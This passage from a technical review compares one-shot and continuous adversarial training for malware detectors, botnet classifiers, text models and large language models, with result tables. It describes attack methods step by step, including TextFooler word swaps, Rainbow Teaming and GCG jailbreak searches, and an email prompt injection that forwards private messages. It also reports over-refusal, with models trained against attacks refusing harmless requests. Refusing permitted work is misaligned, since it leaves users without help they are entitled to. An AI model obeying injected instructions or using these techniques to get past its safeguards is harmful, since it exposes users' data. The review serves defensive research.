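- Disp moves a block of instructions elsewhere in the file, connects it with jumps and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing.
- Kreuk adds bytes to the end of the file.

All three attacks use the network's gradient to choose their edits. IPR and Disp consider one edit at a time and keep it only if it moves the network's internal representation of the file in a direction that raises the loss.

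In earlier work, the IPR attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. At that rate, generating the 220,000 adversarial examples needed for one epoch of training would take 31 years. Lucas and colleagues cut the time per epoch to between one and ten days. They limited each training attack to 10 rounds of edits instead of 200, fixed slow code, and ran more than 140 attacks at once on 13 servers. With a limit of five rounds, the code fixes alone cut the average time from 2,116 to 132 seconds for IPR and from 233 to 63 seconds for the Disp attack.

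Each process fetched the latest weights before it started an attack. With 140 attacks running at once and four adversarial examples in each weight update, an example might be about 35 updates old when the network trained on it. An example in a one-shot set could be up to 55,000 updates old by the end of the same run.

Lucas and colleagues tested each trained network by attacking it again, using 100 malware files from outside the training set and up to 200 rounds of edits. The table shows the share of files that evaded detection.

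| Attack | Original network | Trained on random edits | Trained on the weakened attack, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Kreuk | 84% | 79% | 30% |
| IPR | 26% | 26% | 6% |

The random edits are of the same types as the attacks' edits, but they aren't aimed at the network. Lucas and colleagues call this data augmentation. A defender could make such edits before training starts, as with a one-shot set. But the result doesn't show how a one-shot set of real attacks would perform, because those attacks would at least target the original network. It does show that a network can learn very little from examples even when they are valid programs. Aiming the edits also takes little extra time, at most 20% more for Disp and Kreuk.

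Training on weak versions of an attack made the detector more resistant to the full attack. Training on a single round of Disp edits, which takes 28 seconds per file, cut the success rate of the full 200-round attack from 90% to 30%. Ten rounds took 101 seconds and cut it to 9%. However, training on larger edits could make the detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk examples that added up to 5% to the file size, the share of unaltered malware caught fell from 96% to 17%, so all three attacks then succeeded 94% of the time.

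### What one round would cost here

Most of the gain in robustness came early in training. Averaged over several settings, Disp's success rate fell from 90% to 21% in the first 10,000 updates, then only to 14% by the end of the epoch. Detection of unaltered malware recovered more slowly, rising from 89.8% after 10,000 updates to 94.8% after 55,000.

These figures weaken the usual argument for one-shot retraining, which is that it needs fewer attacks. The training set contained 101,164 files that the attacks could handle, so one round of attacking each file once would take about 101,000 attacks. The first 10,000 updates of continuous training used only 40,000 attacks, all against a recent version of the network, and a full epoch used about twice as many as one round would. The difference is small because Lucas and colleagues started from a trained detector and needed only one epoch. Training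 from scratch for 100 epochs would take far more attacks.

Their warning about making many variants of a few files also applies to one-shot retraining. Each file contains some bytes that none of the attacks can change, and a network that sees the same few files repeatedly can learn to recognise those bytes. It would then classify the whole adversarial set correctly without learning anything about the edits. If the number of attacks is fixed, it is better to attack many files once than a few files many times.

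Protection against one attack carried over only partly to the others. Disp still succeeded 81% of the time against a network trained on IPR. A network trained on all three attacks did better, with average attack success rates of 14% for Disp, 13% for IPR and 21% for Kreuk, but it detected only 91% of unaltered malware. It also detected 49% of files altered with edits not used in training, such as renamed or added sections, compared with 23% for the original network.

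### Training on programs that no longer run

The same study tried an invalid perturbation called Greedy, which finds the bytes that most affect the classification and overwrites them with values that raise the loss. The altered files usually won't run. Greedy made the network somewhat more robust to all three attacks, but the network also missed more unaltered malware.

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) improved this method with GreedyBlock. GreedyBlock overwrites one to five solid blocks of bytes instead of scattered ones, because Disp and Kreuk also place their evasive bytes side by side. It alters one file in each batch instead of half the batch, which protects accuracy on unaltered files. The network also trains with dropout, which sets a random part of its input and of some later layers to zero, so that it can't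 depend on a few bytes. GreedyBlock computes new perturbations against the current network throughout training, so this is continuous adversarial training with an attack that needs little compute.

The table shows the most robust network from each kind of training, and the last column gives the total computing time on one machine. The Disp and Kreuk attacks could add up to 5% to the file size in these tests.

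| Training | IPR success | Disp success | Kreuk success | Malware caught, unaltered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| IPR | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 |
| Disp | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 |
| Kreuk | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 |

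GreedyBlock does better than training on all three real attacks in every column, and takes about a sixteenth of the time. Some of that lead is probably luck, because the GreedyBlock network is the best of 375 that the researchers trained with different settings, and they picked it by its results on the same 100 test files. The 11 days don't include the several months it took to attack all 375 networks. GreedyBlock also differs from Greedy in its blocks, dropout and length of training, so the table can't show which of these matters most.

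Even so, the result is the opposite of that for the malware random forest, where one-shot retraining on invalid examples did not help. The most likely reason is that GreedyBlock copies the main feature of the real attacks, a run of evasive bytes, whereas the forest's invalid examples barely changed the files. How closely training examples resemble real attacks may matter more than whether they are valid.

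### Botnet traffic and other tables of features

A study by Dyrmishi and colleagues also supports this idea. They trained neural networks to recognise traffic from three botnets (networks of hijacked computers) called Neris, Rbot and Virut. Each input is a row of numbers that summarise network connections, and many of the numbers depend on one another. For example, if one column holds the number of connections and another the average bytes per connection, their product must equal the total bytes in a third.

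PGD changes each number separately, and all its examples broke at least one such rule. FENCE, the realistic attack, sorts related features into families. It finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family so the rules still hold. A binary search keeps the total change within the budget.

The networks underwent continuous adversarial training for 10 epochs, with five attack steps per example, and were then tested against 100 steps of the FENCE attack. The attacker only tried to get botnet traffic classified as normal.

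| Botnet | Training | Area under the ROC curve | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 0.975 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 0.973 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0.966 | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 0.635 | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.635 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 0.596 | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 0.800 | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.788 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 0.719 | 100% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain PGD's success by its similarity to FENCE. The two attacks moved the inputs in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 for Neris, 0.97 for Rbot and 0.90 for Virut. Both also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. FENCE significantly changed only one other feature. A network that learns not to rely on the port 443 count therefore counters most of the effect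 of either attack.

They also describe the attacks as similarly aggressive, but in their measurements FENCE moved the inputs about four times as far as PGD did for Neris and Virut. The direction of the changes and the shared feature are better explanations than the size of the changes.

The perfect scores need some caution. A network that labelled all traffic as botnet traffic would also score 100%, and the study reports no false-alarm rates. The area under the curve doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well a network ranks its inputs, regardless of the threshold. For Rbot, the ranking was poor even before adversarial training, with an area of 0.635, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores may also rest on few examples. Botnet traffic makes up 0.74% of the Virut data, so if the 5,000 test examples have the same share, the Virut score rests on about 37 of them. An attack that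 succeeded 2% of the time would have almost an even chance of failing on all 37. The paper's text also conflicts with three scores of exactly 100%, since it gives 99.70% in one place and a gap of 0.7 points between PGD and FENCE training in another.

Neris is the most convincing case, because robust accuracy rose from 0% to 100% while the area under the curve hardly changed. The result would be more convincing if it also held against a second attack. FENCE follows gradients, which adversarial training can make misleading, so a search such as MoEvA2 with the traffic rules built in would be a useful check.

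PGD is preferable here mainly because training with it did less damage to the ranking of unaltered traffic than training with FENCE, especially for Virut. Computing time matters less. FENCE needs about one second per example, and the Neris training set has only about 1,060 botnet examples, so attacking all of them takes less than 20 minutes per epoch.

Credit applications and card payments also come as tables with rules that relate the columns, and a builder who wants a realistic attack on them may have to write much of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on such data and found that several check each feature separately and ignore these relationships, so they can produce rows that no real customer could have. Moving FENCE to a new field means rewriting most of its components, so PGD is worth trying first on a table if the builder can get some realistic examples to test the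 result.

### Swapping words in reviews

Text attacks are faster than malware attacks, but the network still has to answer many queries for each example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the network's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out words like "the" and "when".
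2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 close synonyms and keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Try each synonym in the sentence and discard any that changes the sentence's overall meaning too much, according to a separate language model.
4. If any remaining synonym changes the label, use the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise use the one that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

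BERT, a widely used language network, correctly classified 86.0% of short film reviews as positive or negative before the TextFooler attack and 11.5% after it. The attack changed about one word in six and needed 166 queries per review.

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on clean sentences and then for four epochs on adversarial versions of every sentence, regenerated each epoch. They compared TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, with DeepWordBug, which misspells words, such as changing "poorly" to "pKorly". A proofreading program corrected or caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. They tested with TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack.

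| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, TextFooler | Robust accuracy, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | Ordinary | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
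| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| News topics | Ordinary | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| News topics | DeepWordBug | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on TextFooler helped in every case and also helped against PWWS, so the networks learned something about synonyms in general. But the best robust accuracy in the table is below 46%, and more than 80% of TextFooler attacks on film reviews still succeeded.

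Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the DeepWordBug training to 20 epochs, with new examples in each, but robust accuracy never reached the level that five epochs with TextFooler had achieved. The two attacks matched closely in direction and size, but TextFooler's examples were more spread out within the network's internal representation. For positive film reviews, their total distance from the centre of the group was 72% larger. An attack that takes less computation can therefore match the real one on average but miss large parts of the region its examples occupy.

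### A fixed set of the same reviews

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tried one-shot retraining on the same collection of film reviews. They ran TextFooler on all 9,595 training reviews, which gave 7,382 adversarial examples. They added these to the training set, trained BERT on the expanded set for 10 epochs, and ran TextFooler again on 1,000 test reviews. Averaged over five training runs, the retrained network was about as easy to fool as one trained only on the original reviews.

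They repeated this with a stricter version of TextFooler that produces better sentences. It found only 825 examples, and robustness again did not change significantly. The quality of the examples did affect clean accuracy, which fell slightly with the ordinary examples and rose slightly with the stricter ones.

DistilBERT gained 12 points with adversarial examples renewed in each epoch, while BERT gained nothing measurable from a fixed set. Renewal may not explain this difference, because the two studies also differ in the number and share of adversarial examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues used several times as many, and their last four epochs contained nothing else, whereas adversarial examples made up only 43% of the set that Morris and colleagues used. A fair test would train the same network under two conditions, with the same number and share of adversarial examples, and renew them in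 only one. Without such a test, the film-review results show that one round of TextFooler can fail completely, but they don't show that it failed because the examples were fixed.

Renewing the adversarial examples each epoch is practical for data of this size. At 0.7 seconds per example, attacking about 9,000 short reviews takes under two hours, so four adversarial epochs take about seven hours. The Yelp dataset has 560,000 restaurant and business reviews, and TextFooler needs about five times as many queries for each because they are longer. If time grows in proportion to the number of queries, one pass would take more than three weeks on a single machine. A builder could instead attack a different random sample in each epoch, as long as the samples together cover enough of the data.

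### Distracting sentences in reading tests

Some attacks on text don't rely on small changes at all. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked networks that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia by copying out the relevant words. Their attack, AddSent, adds one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph:

1. Change the question so that it asks something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
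2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, from a list with one false answer for each of 26 types.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 rules. Here the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five people correct the grammar and three more reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

The attack tries the approved sentences on the network and keeps the most damaging one. Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the true one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang point out that these systems fail to react when changed words alter the meaning, which is the opposite of image networks' usual weakness of reacting too strongly to meaningless changes.

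A network retrained on such examples can learn a shortcut. The misleading sentence always comes last and its false answer is drawn from a short list, so the network can do well on the adversarial set by ignoring the last sentence or by never answering "Central Park". *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, a 2018 paper on AddSent, describes this problem and proposes AddSentDiverse as a remedy, which puts the misleading sentence at a random place in the paragraph and uses a wider range of false answers. The paper also gives the network extra features that mark relationships such as opposite meanings, and finds that the network needs both these features and the more varied examples.

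Renewing the examples would not prevent this shortcut, because a new AddSent example made against the latest network still has its extra sentence at the end. For this kind of attack, the variety of the examples matters more than how recent they are. A simpler version of the attack adds any approved sentence at random without querying the network, so its examples can't go out of date. It lowered the average score of four systems from 75.6% to 43.4%.

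Continuous training with an attack that needs little compute did not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes BERT networks trained with gradient-based perturbations instead of added sentences. The best of them also scored highest on AddSent, but mostly because it answered ordinary questions better; it was only slightly more resistant to misleading sentences. This fits the pattern in the malware and botnet results, because small perturbations along the gradient have little in common with a well-formed sentence about the wrong television company.

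### When one round is a reasonable choice

One round of retraining makes the most sense when the attack can't run alongside training. AddSent can't, because people have to edit and check each sentence. One round also makes sense when a defender has a collection of real past attacks but no tool to make more. In both cases the defender should make the attacks more varied by attacking many different inputs and changing anything the attack always does the same way.

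One-shot retraining is also reasonable when the attacker has to reuse old examples and can't query the new network, or when the examples don't depend on the network. A fixed set of examples is then less risky, though the network can still learn a shortcut from it.

If the only obstacle is computing time, the defender should first count the attacks each method needs. One round over N inputs takes N attacks. Continuous training from an existing network takes the number of weight updates multiplied by the number of adversarial examples in each, which for MalConv's first 10,000 updates came to less than half of N. A defender with enough computing time for one round can usually divide the same attacks into several smaller groups, run each group against the latest weights and keep the earlier examples in the training set. This adds no attacks but takes longer, because each group has to finish before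 the next can start. With hundreds of machines and a deadline of a day, running all the attacks at once may be the only practical option.

Training against an attack that takes less compute is worth trying before either, as long as that attack resembles the realistic one. PGD resembled the realistic attack on botnet traffic, and GreedyBlock resembled the one on raw bytes. Misspellings only partly resembled synonym attacks, and gradient perturbations hardly resembled added sentences. The defender still needs the realistic attack to find out how close the resemblance is, but testing on about 100 inputs takes far fewer runs than training does.

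## Large language models

A developer can train a language model on attacks in the same two ways as a classifier, using acceptable answers instead of correct labels. A language model receives a text, called a prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one-shot retraining, the developer collects prompts that make the model misbehave, pairs each with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. In continuous adversarial training, the developer searches for new attacks on the current model between weight updates.

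In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider who hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that produce the unwanted response. Another language model normally judges the responses, so the figures include some judging errors.

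### One round, then a second search

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tried one round of fine-tuning on Llama 2-chat 7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. Their search for attack prompts fills a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. A judge compares the new prompt with the one already in that cell and keeps whichever draws the more harmful response. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the cells held a prompt that drew a harmful response.

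They ran this search 15 times, which gave 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of them, using refusals written by a larger model as the answers, and kept 300 for testing. Then they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model.

| Attack prompts | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts from searches on the original model | 92% | 0.3% |
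| Prompts from a new search on the model under test | 92% | 39% |

Testing with the stored prompts alone would have made the model look almost immune. In the fresh attack, the search found a working prompt for 39% of the combinations of harm and style within 2,000 steps. That figure is not the share of attempts that succeeded, and a longer search might raise it.

One round of adversarial training cut the search's successes by more than half, whereas training BERT on a fixed set of TextFooler examples had given it no measurable protection. The difference may be partly due to the grid, which forces the training prompts to vary. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds to make the model more robust, but didn't test this.

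The side effects looked small, with scores for school mathematics, general knowledge and helpfulness each falling by less than one percentage point. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, which is the obvious risk when every training example ends in a refusal.

The choice of source model also matters. Prompts found by searching on Mistral 7B, a less cautious model, succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, while prompts found on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded against Mistral 7B 64% of the time. A developer who trains a model on a fixed set of prompts found on a less cautious one may therefore be using prompts that the model already refuses.

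### A pool of prompts that changes during training

Renewing the attacks throughout training is difficult if each attack is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, worked with an attack called GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a prompt and uses the model's gradients to improve the string. Making one attack prompt from scratch took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights. Their training method, R2D2, therefore stores a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time, much as ATTA does with image perturbations. It makes 500 weight updates, each in three steps:

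1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each, using the current weights.
2. Compute a loss that rewards a fixed refusal and penalises the harmful answer.
3. Add the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, and update the weights.

Every 50 updates, R2D2 also resets a random fifth of the pool so the prompts don't all become alike. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

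Mazeika and colleagues compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but was not trained against attacks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack in the test | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt | 58.8% | 48.0% |
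| TAP, which explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 nearly eliminated GCG's successes but did little against PAIR and TAP. GCG's strings are mostly gibberish, while PAIR and TAP produce fluent requests, so the model had seen few attacks like theirs in training. Generating new GCG strings throughout training can't fix this, because the new strings are also mostly gibberish. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different attacks.

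The one-shot set of fluent prompts from Rainbow Teaming lowered PAIR's success rate from 14% to 0% on a different set of harmful requests. PAIR had rarely succeeded against that model even before retraining, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the pattern from malware and botnet traffic, where it mattered a great deal how closely the training attacks resembled real ones.

### Another meaning of "continuous"

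In work on language models, the word "continuous" in "continuous adversarial training" often describes the perturbations, not when the developer generates them. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker who changes text has to replace whole tokens, but embeddings can change by any small amount. A continuous attack adds a small perturbation to each embedding, as PGD does to pixels.

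Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their method, CAT, computes each perturbation in ten gradient steps and limits its Euclidean length. It is continuous in both senses because it attacks the current model before every update. R2D2 also renews its attacks during training, but Xhonneux and colleagues call it discrete because it changes tokens. They treat fine-tuning on a ready-made set of attack prompts as a separate approach, dataset augmentation, because it doesn't adapt to the model's current weaknesses. A developer could perturb the embeddings once, store the results and retrain on them, which would be a continuous attack in a one-shot procedure.

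Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ the harmful answer and f the probability that the model gives to an answer. CAT minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first average makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer ŷ less likely under attack. The second covers ordinary requests with helpful answers, and without it the model may learn to refuse everything. The attack chooses δ to make ŷ as likely as possible. This makes δ the worst case only for the term with ŷ, so the argument from Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to the other terms.

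Users cannot type a perturbed embedding, so these examples are as unrealistic as the impossible rows of botnet data that PGD generated. The experiments tested whether training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks in real text. Each attack used 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests refused |
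|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 57.5% |

The harmless test also had 40 requests, so the 1% must be a rounding or printing error, but the difference from R2D2 is too large for the error to matter. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". It also gave dangerous instructions if the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. This is the same kind of shortcut as ignoring the last sentence in AddSent, and training on newer attacks for the same requests would not have removed it.

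CAT also makes models refuse some harmless requests. Of 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions in chat format, R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. On Phi-3-Mini, CAT raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.5% to 35% and didn't lower PAIR's success rate of 40%. With CAPO, a variant of CAT that penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, Phi-3-Mini refused 10% of harmless requests and PAIR never succeeded.

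Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but no perturbations gave almost no protection against GCG, so the method depends on the perturbations. However, the study didn't compare renewed perturbations with stored ones, so its results don't show how much the renewal contributes.

CAT needs much less computation than R2D2, though the exact saving is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes through the model. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75. In processor time, R2D2 took roughly 185 times as long, with 128 processor hours compared to about 42 minutes on one A100 for CAT's 780 updates at 3.2 seconds each.

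### A model that attacks itself

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep generating new attacks by having one model play both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a simple request as a more deceptive one, then answers it as the defender. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. Training raises the probability of rewrites and answers that earned high scores, for both roles at once.

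The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker makes them look suspicious without changing what they ask for. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose many rounds.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if a simpler version of the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a refusal scores zero and a harmful answer scores less than zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and bring the average below zero, which can't happen at an equilibrium. The result covers only harm that the judge detects, and the researchers acknowledge that real training may not reach an equilibrium.

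Their experiments come closer than most to a fair comparison of fixed and renewed attacks. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a fixed collection of attack prompts and another by self-play. Both versions used the same learning method and also trained on ordinary conversations.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
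| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Self-play was clearly better than training on fixed attacks on WildJailbreak and slightly better on HarmBench, but no better on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared. Models trained with self-play also refused more harmless requests, although the rates stayed low. The gain on WildJailbreak, the largest of the three, may partly reflect familiarity, since that dataset also supplied the starting requests for self-play.

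All of these test prompts existed before training, so the table doesn't show which version better resists an attacker who studies it. Liu and colleagues did run live attacks, but compared self-play only with the original model. Self-play lowered PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%, AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%, and that of an attack that plans a whole conversation from 76% to 66%. These results don't show whether self-play protects better against live attacks than a fixed set would.

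The attackers' behaviour gives one reason to expect that it might. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, probably because a tactic stops working once the defender learns to handle it. A developer who builds a fixed set of prompts with an automatic attacker should check for repetition. Rainbow Teaming avoids much of it by assigning each prompt a style in advance.

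The rate of wrongful refusals depended heavily on the model and the method. On the suspicious-looking requests, self-play raised it from 1.6% to 6.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.8% to 19.4% for a version of that model without its original safety training. A rival method that perturbs the model's internal representations stopped nearly all harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest requests. An attack success rate near zero means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the model still answers.

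### Google's work on prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests and trains its Gemini models. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise unread emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward private messages to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the private data nor the exact conversation. The testers therefore optimise a single text to work across many invented conversations, then measure how well it works on new ones. They concentrate on such attacks because an attacker could reuse one text against many users with little extra effort.

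Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0, used what it learned to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data, and then attacked Gemini 2.5. Across versions, this resembles repeated retraining. Shi and colleagues use "continuously" to describe their testing, which attacks past, current and future versions, and "adversarial training" for any method that trains on adversarial data. Neither term indicates whether the examples changed during fine-tuning.

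They mainly conclude that training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, provided the developer makes a concerted effort. They also consider training insufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further defences in the software and hardware around the model. Because the company is judging its own product, the favourable finding is less persuasive than the admission that training isn't enough.

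They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they follow injected instructions better too. A fixed set of prompts can also go out of date this way. If a developer improves a model's general abilities without changing its safety training, the new version may have weaknesses that prompts collected from the previous version don't cover.

### What adaptive attacks did to trained defences

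*The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks on twelve published defences for language models. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence, ran it with a large amount of computation and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They used gradients, reinforcement learning and automated search, and also held a competition with more than 500 people.

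Three of the twelve defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune a model on adversarial examples. Their designers had hoped that training on varied attacks would also protect against new ones. None of the twelve proved robust. The study didn't compare training schedules, so it doesn't show whether training on renewed attacks protects a model better than training on fixed ones.

Another defence, RPO, closely resembles one-shot retraining but does not change the model's weights. It optimises a protective text against a collection of attacks and adds it to every prompt. New attacks on RPO succeeded 98% of the time when found with reinforcement learning and 96% when found with gradients. Two simpler defences, which mark or repeat parts of the prompt, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stored attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks found by a new search succeeded.

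These tests are hard to pass because the attackers had ample computing power and time to adapt. A defence that fails them may still stop casual attackers or slow an attack. The study also points to a limit on continuous training. For image classifiers, simple programs find adversarial examples better than people do, so training can include nearly the strongest attack. Against language models, however, skilled people still often do better than automatic attacks, and a developer can't ask hundreds of people for new jailbreaks between weight updates.

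### When a fixed set makes sense

Computing time is a weaker argument for training on a fixed set of attacks with language models than with malware. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but the difference disappeared when both versions also trained on ordinary conversations. Perturbing embeddings takes less than an hour on one processor for a small model. These figures come from models with at most 14 billion weights, so a developer of a much larger model would need to measure computing time again.

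As with AddSent, a fixed set makes sense when people write the attacks. It also suits an urgent repair, when a particular jailbreak is already circulating and the developer wants to stop it within days. Rewording each prompt can give such a set the variety it needs. A developer can also start with the human-written attacks and regenerate only the automated ones.

With either method, the training data should include harmless requests that resemble the attacks in wording and grammar, so that the model doesn't learn the same shortcut as R2D2. It should also include ordinary conversations. Self-play without them lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score in a comparison of answer quality from 36.9% to 21.0%, but the score was 38.1% when they were included.

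Models that are retrained on new attacks can also lose protection against old ones. This can happen with both R2D2, which regularly resets part of its pool, and self-play, which generates new prompts during training. The remedy is again to keep the old attacks in the training data, which takes little storage for text. A few old attacks can be held out of training and used to test whether old jailbreaks have started working again. That test should accompany a fresh attack on the new model and a count of the harmless requests it refuses.
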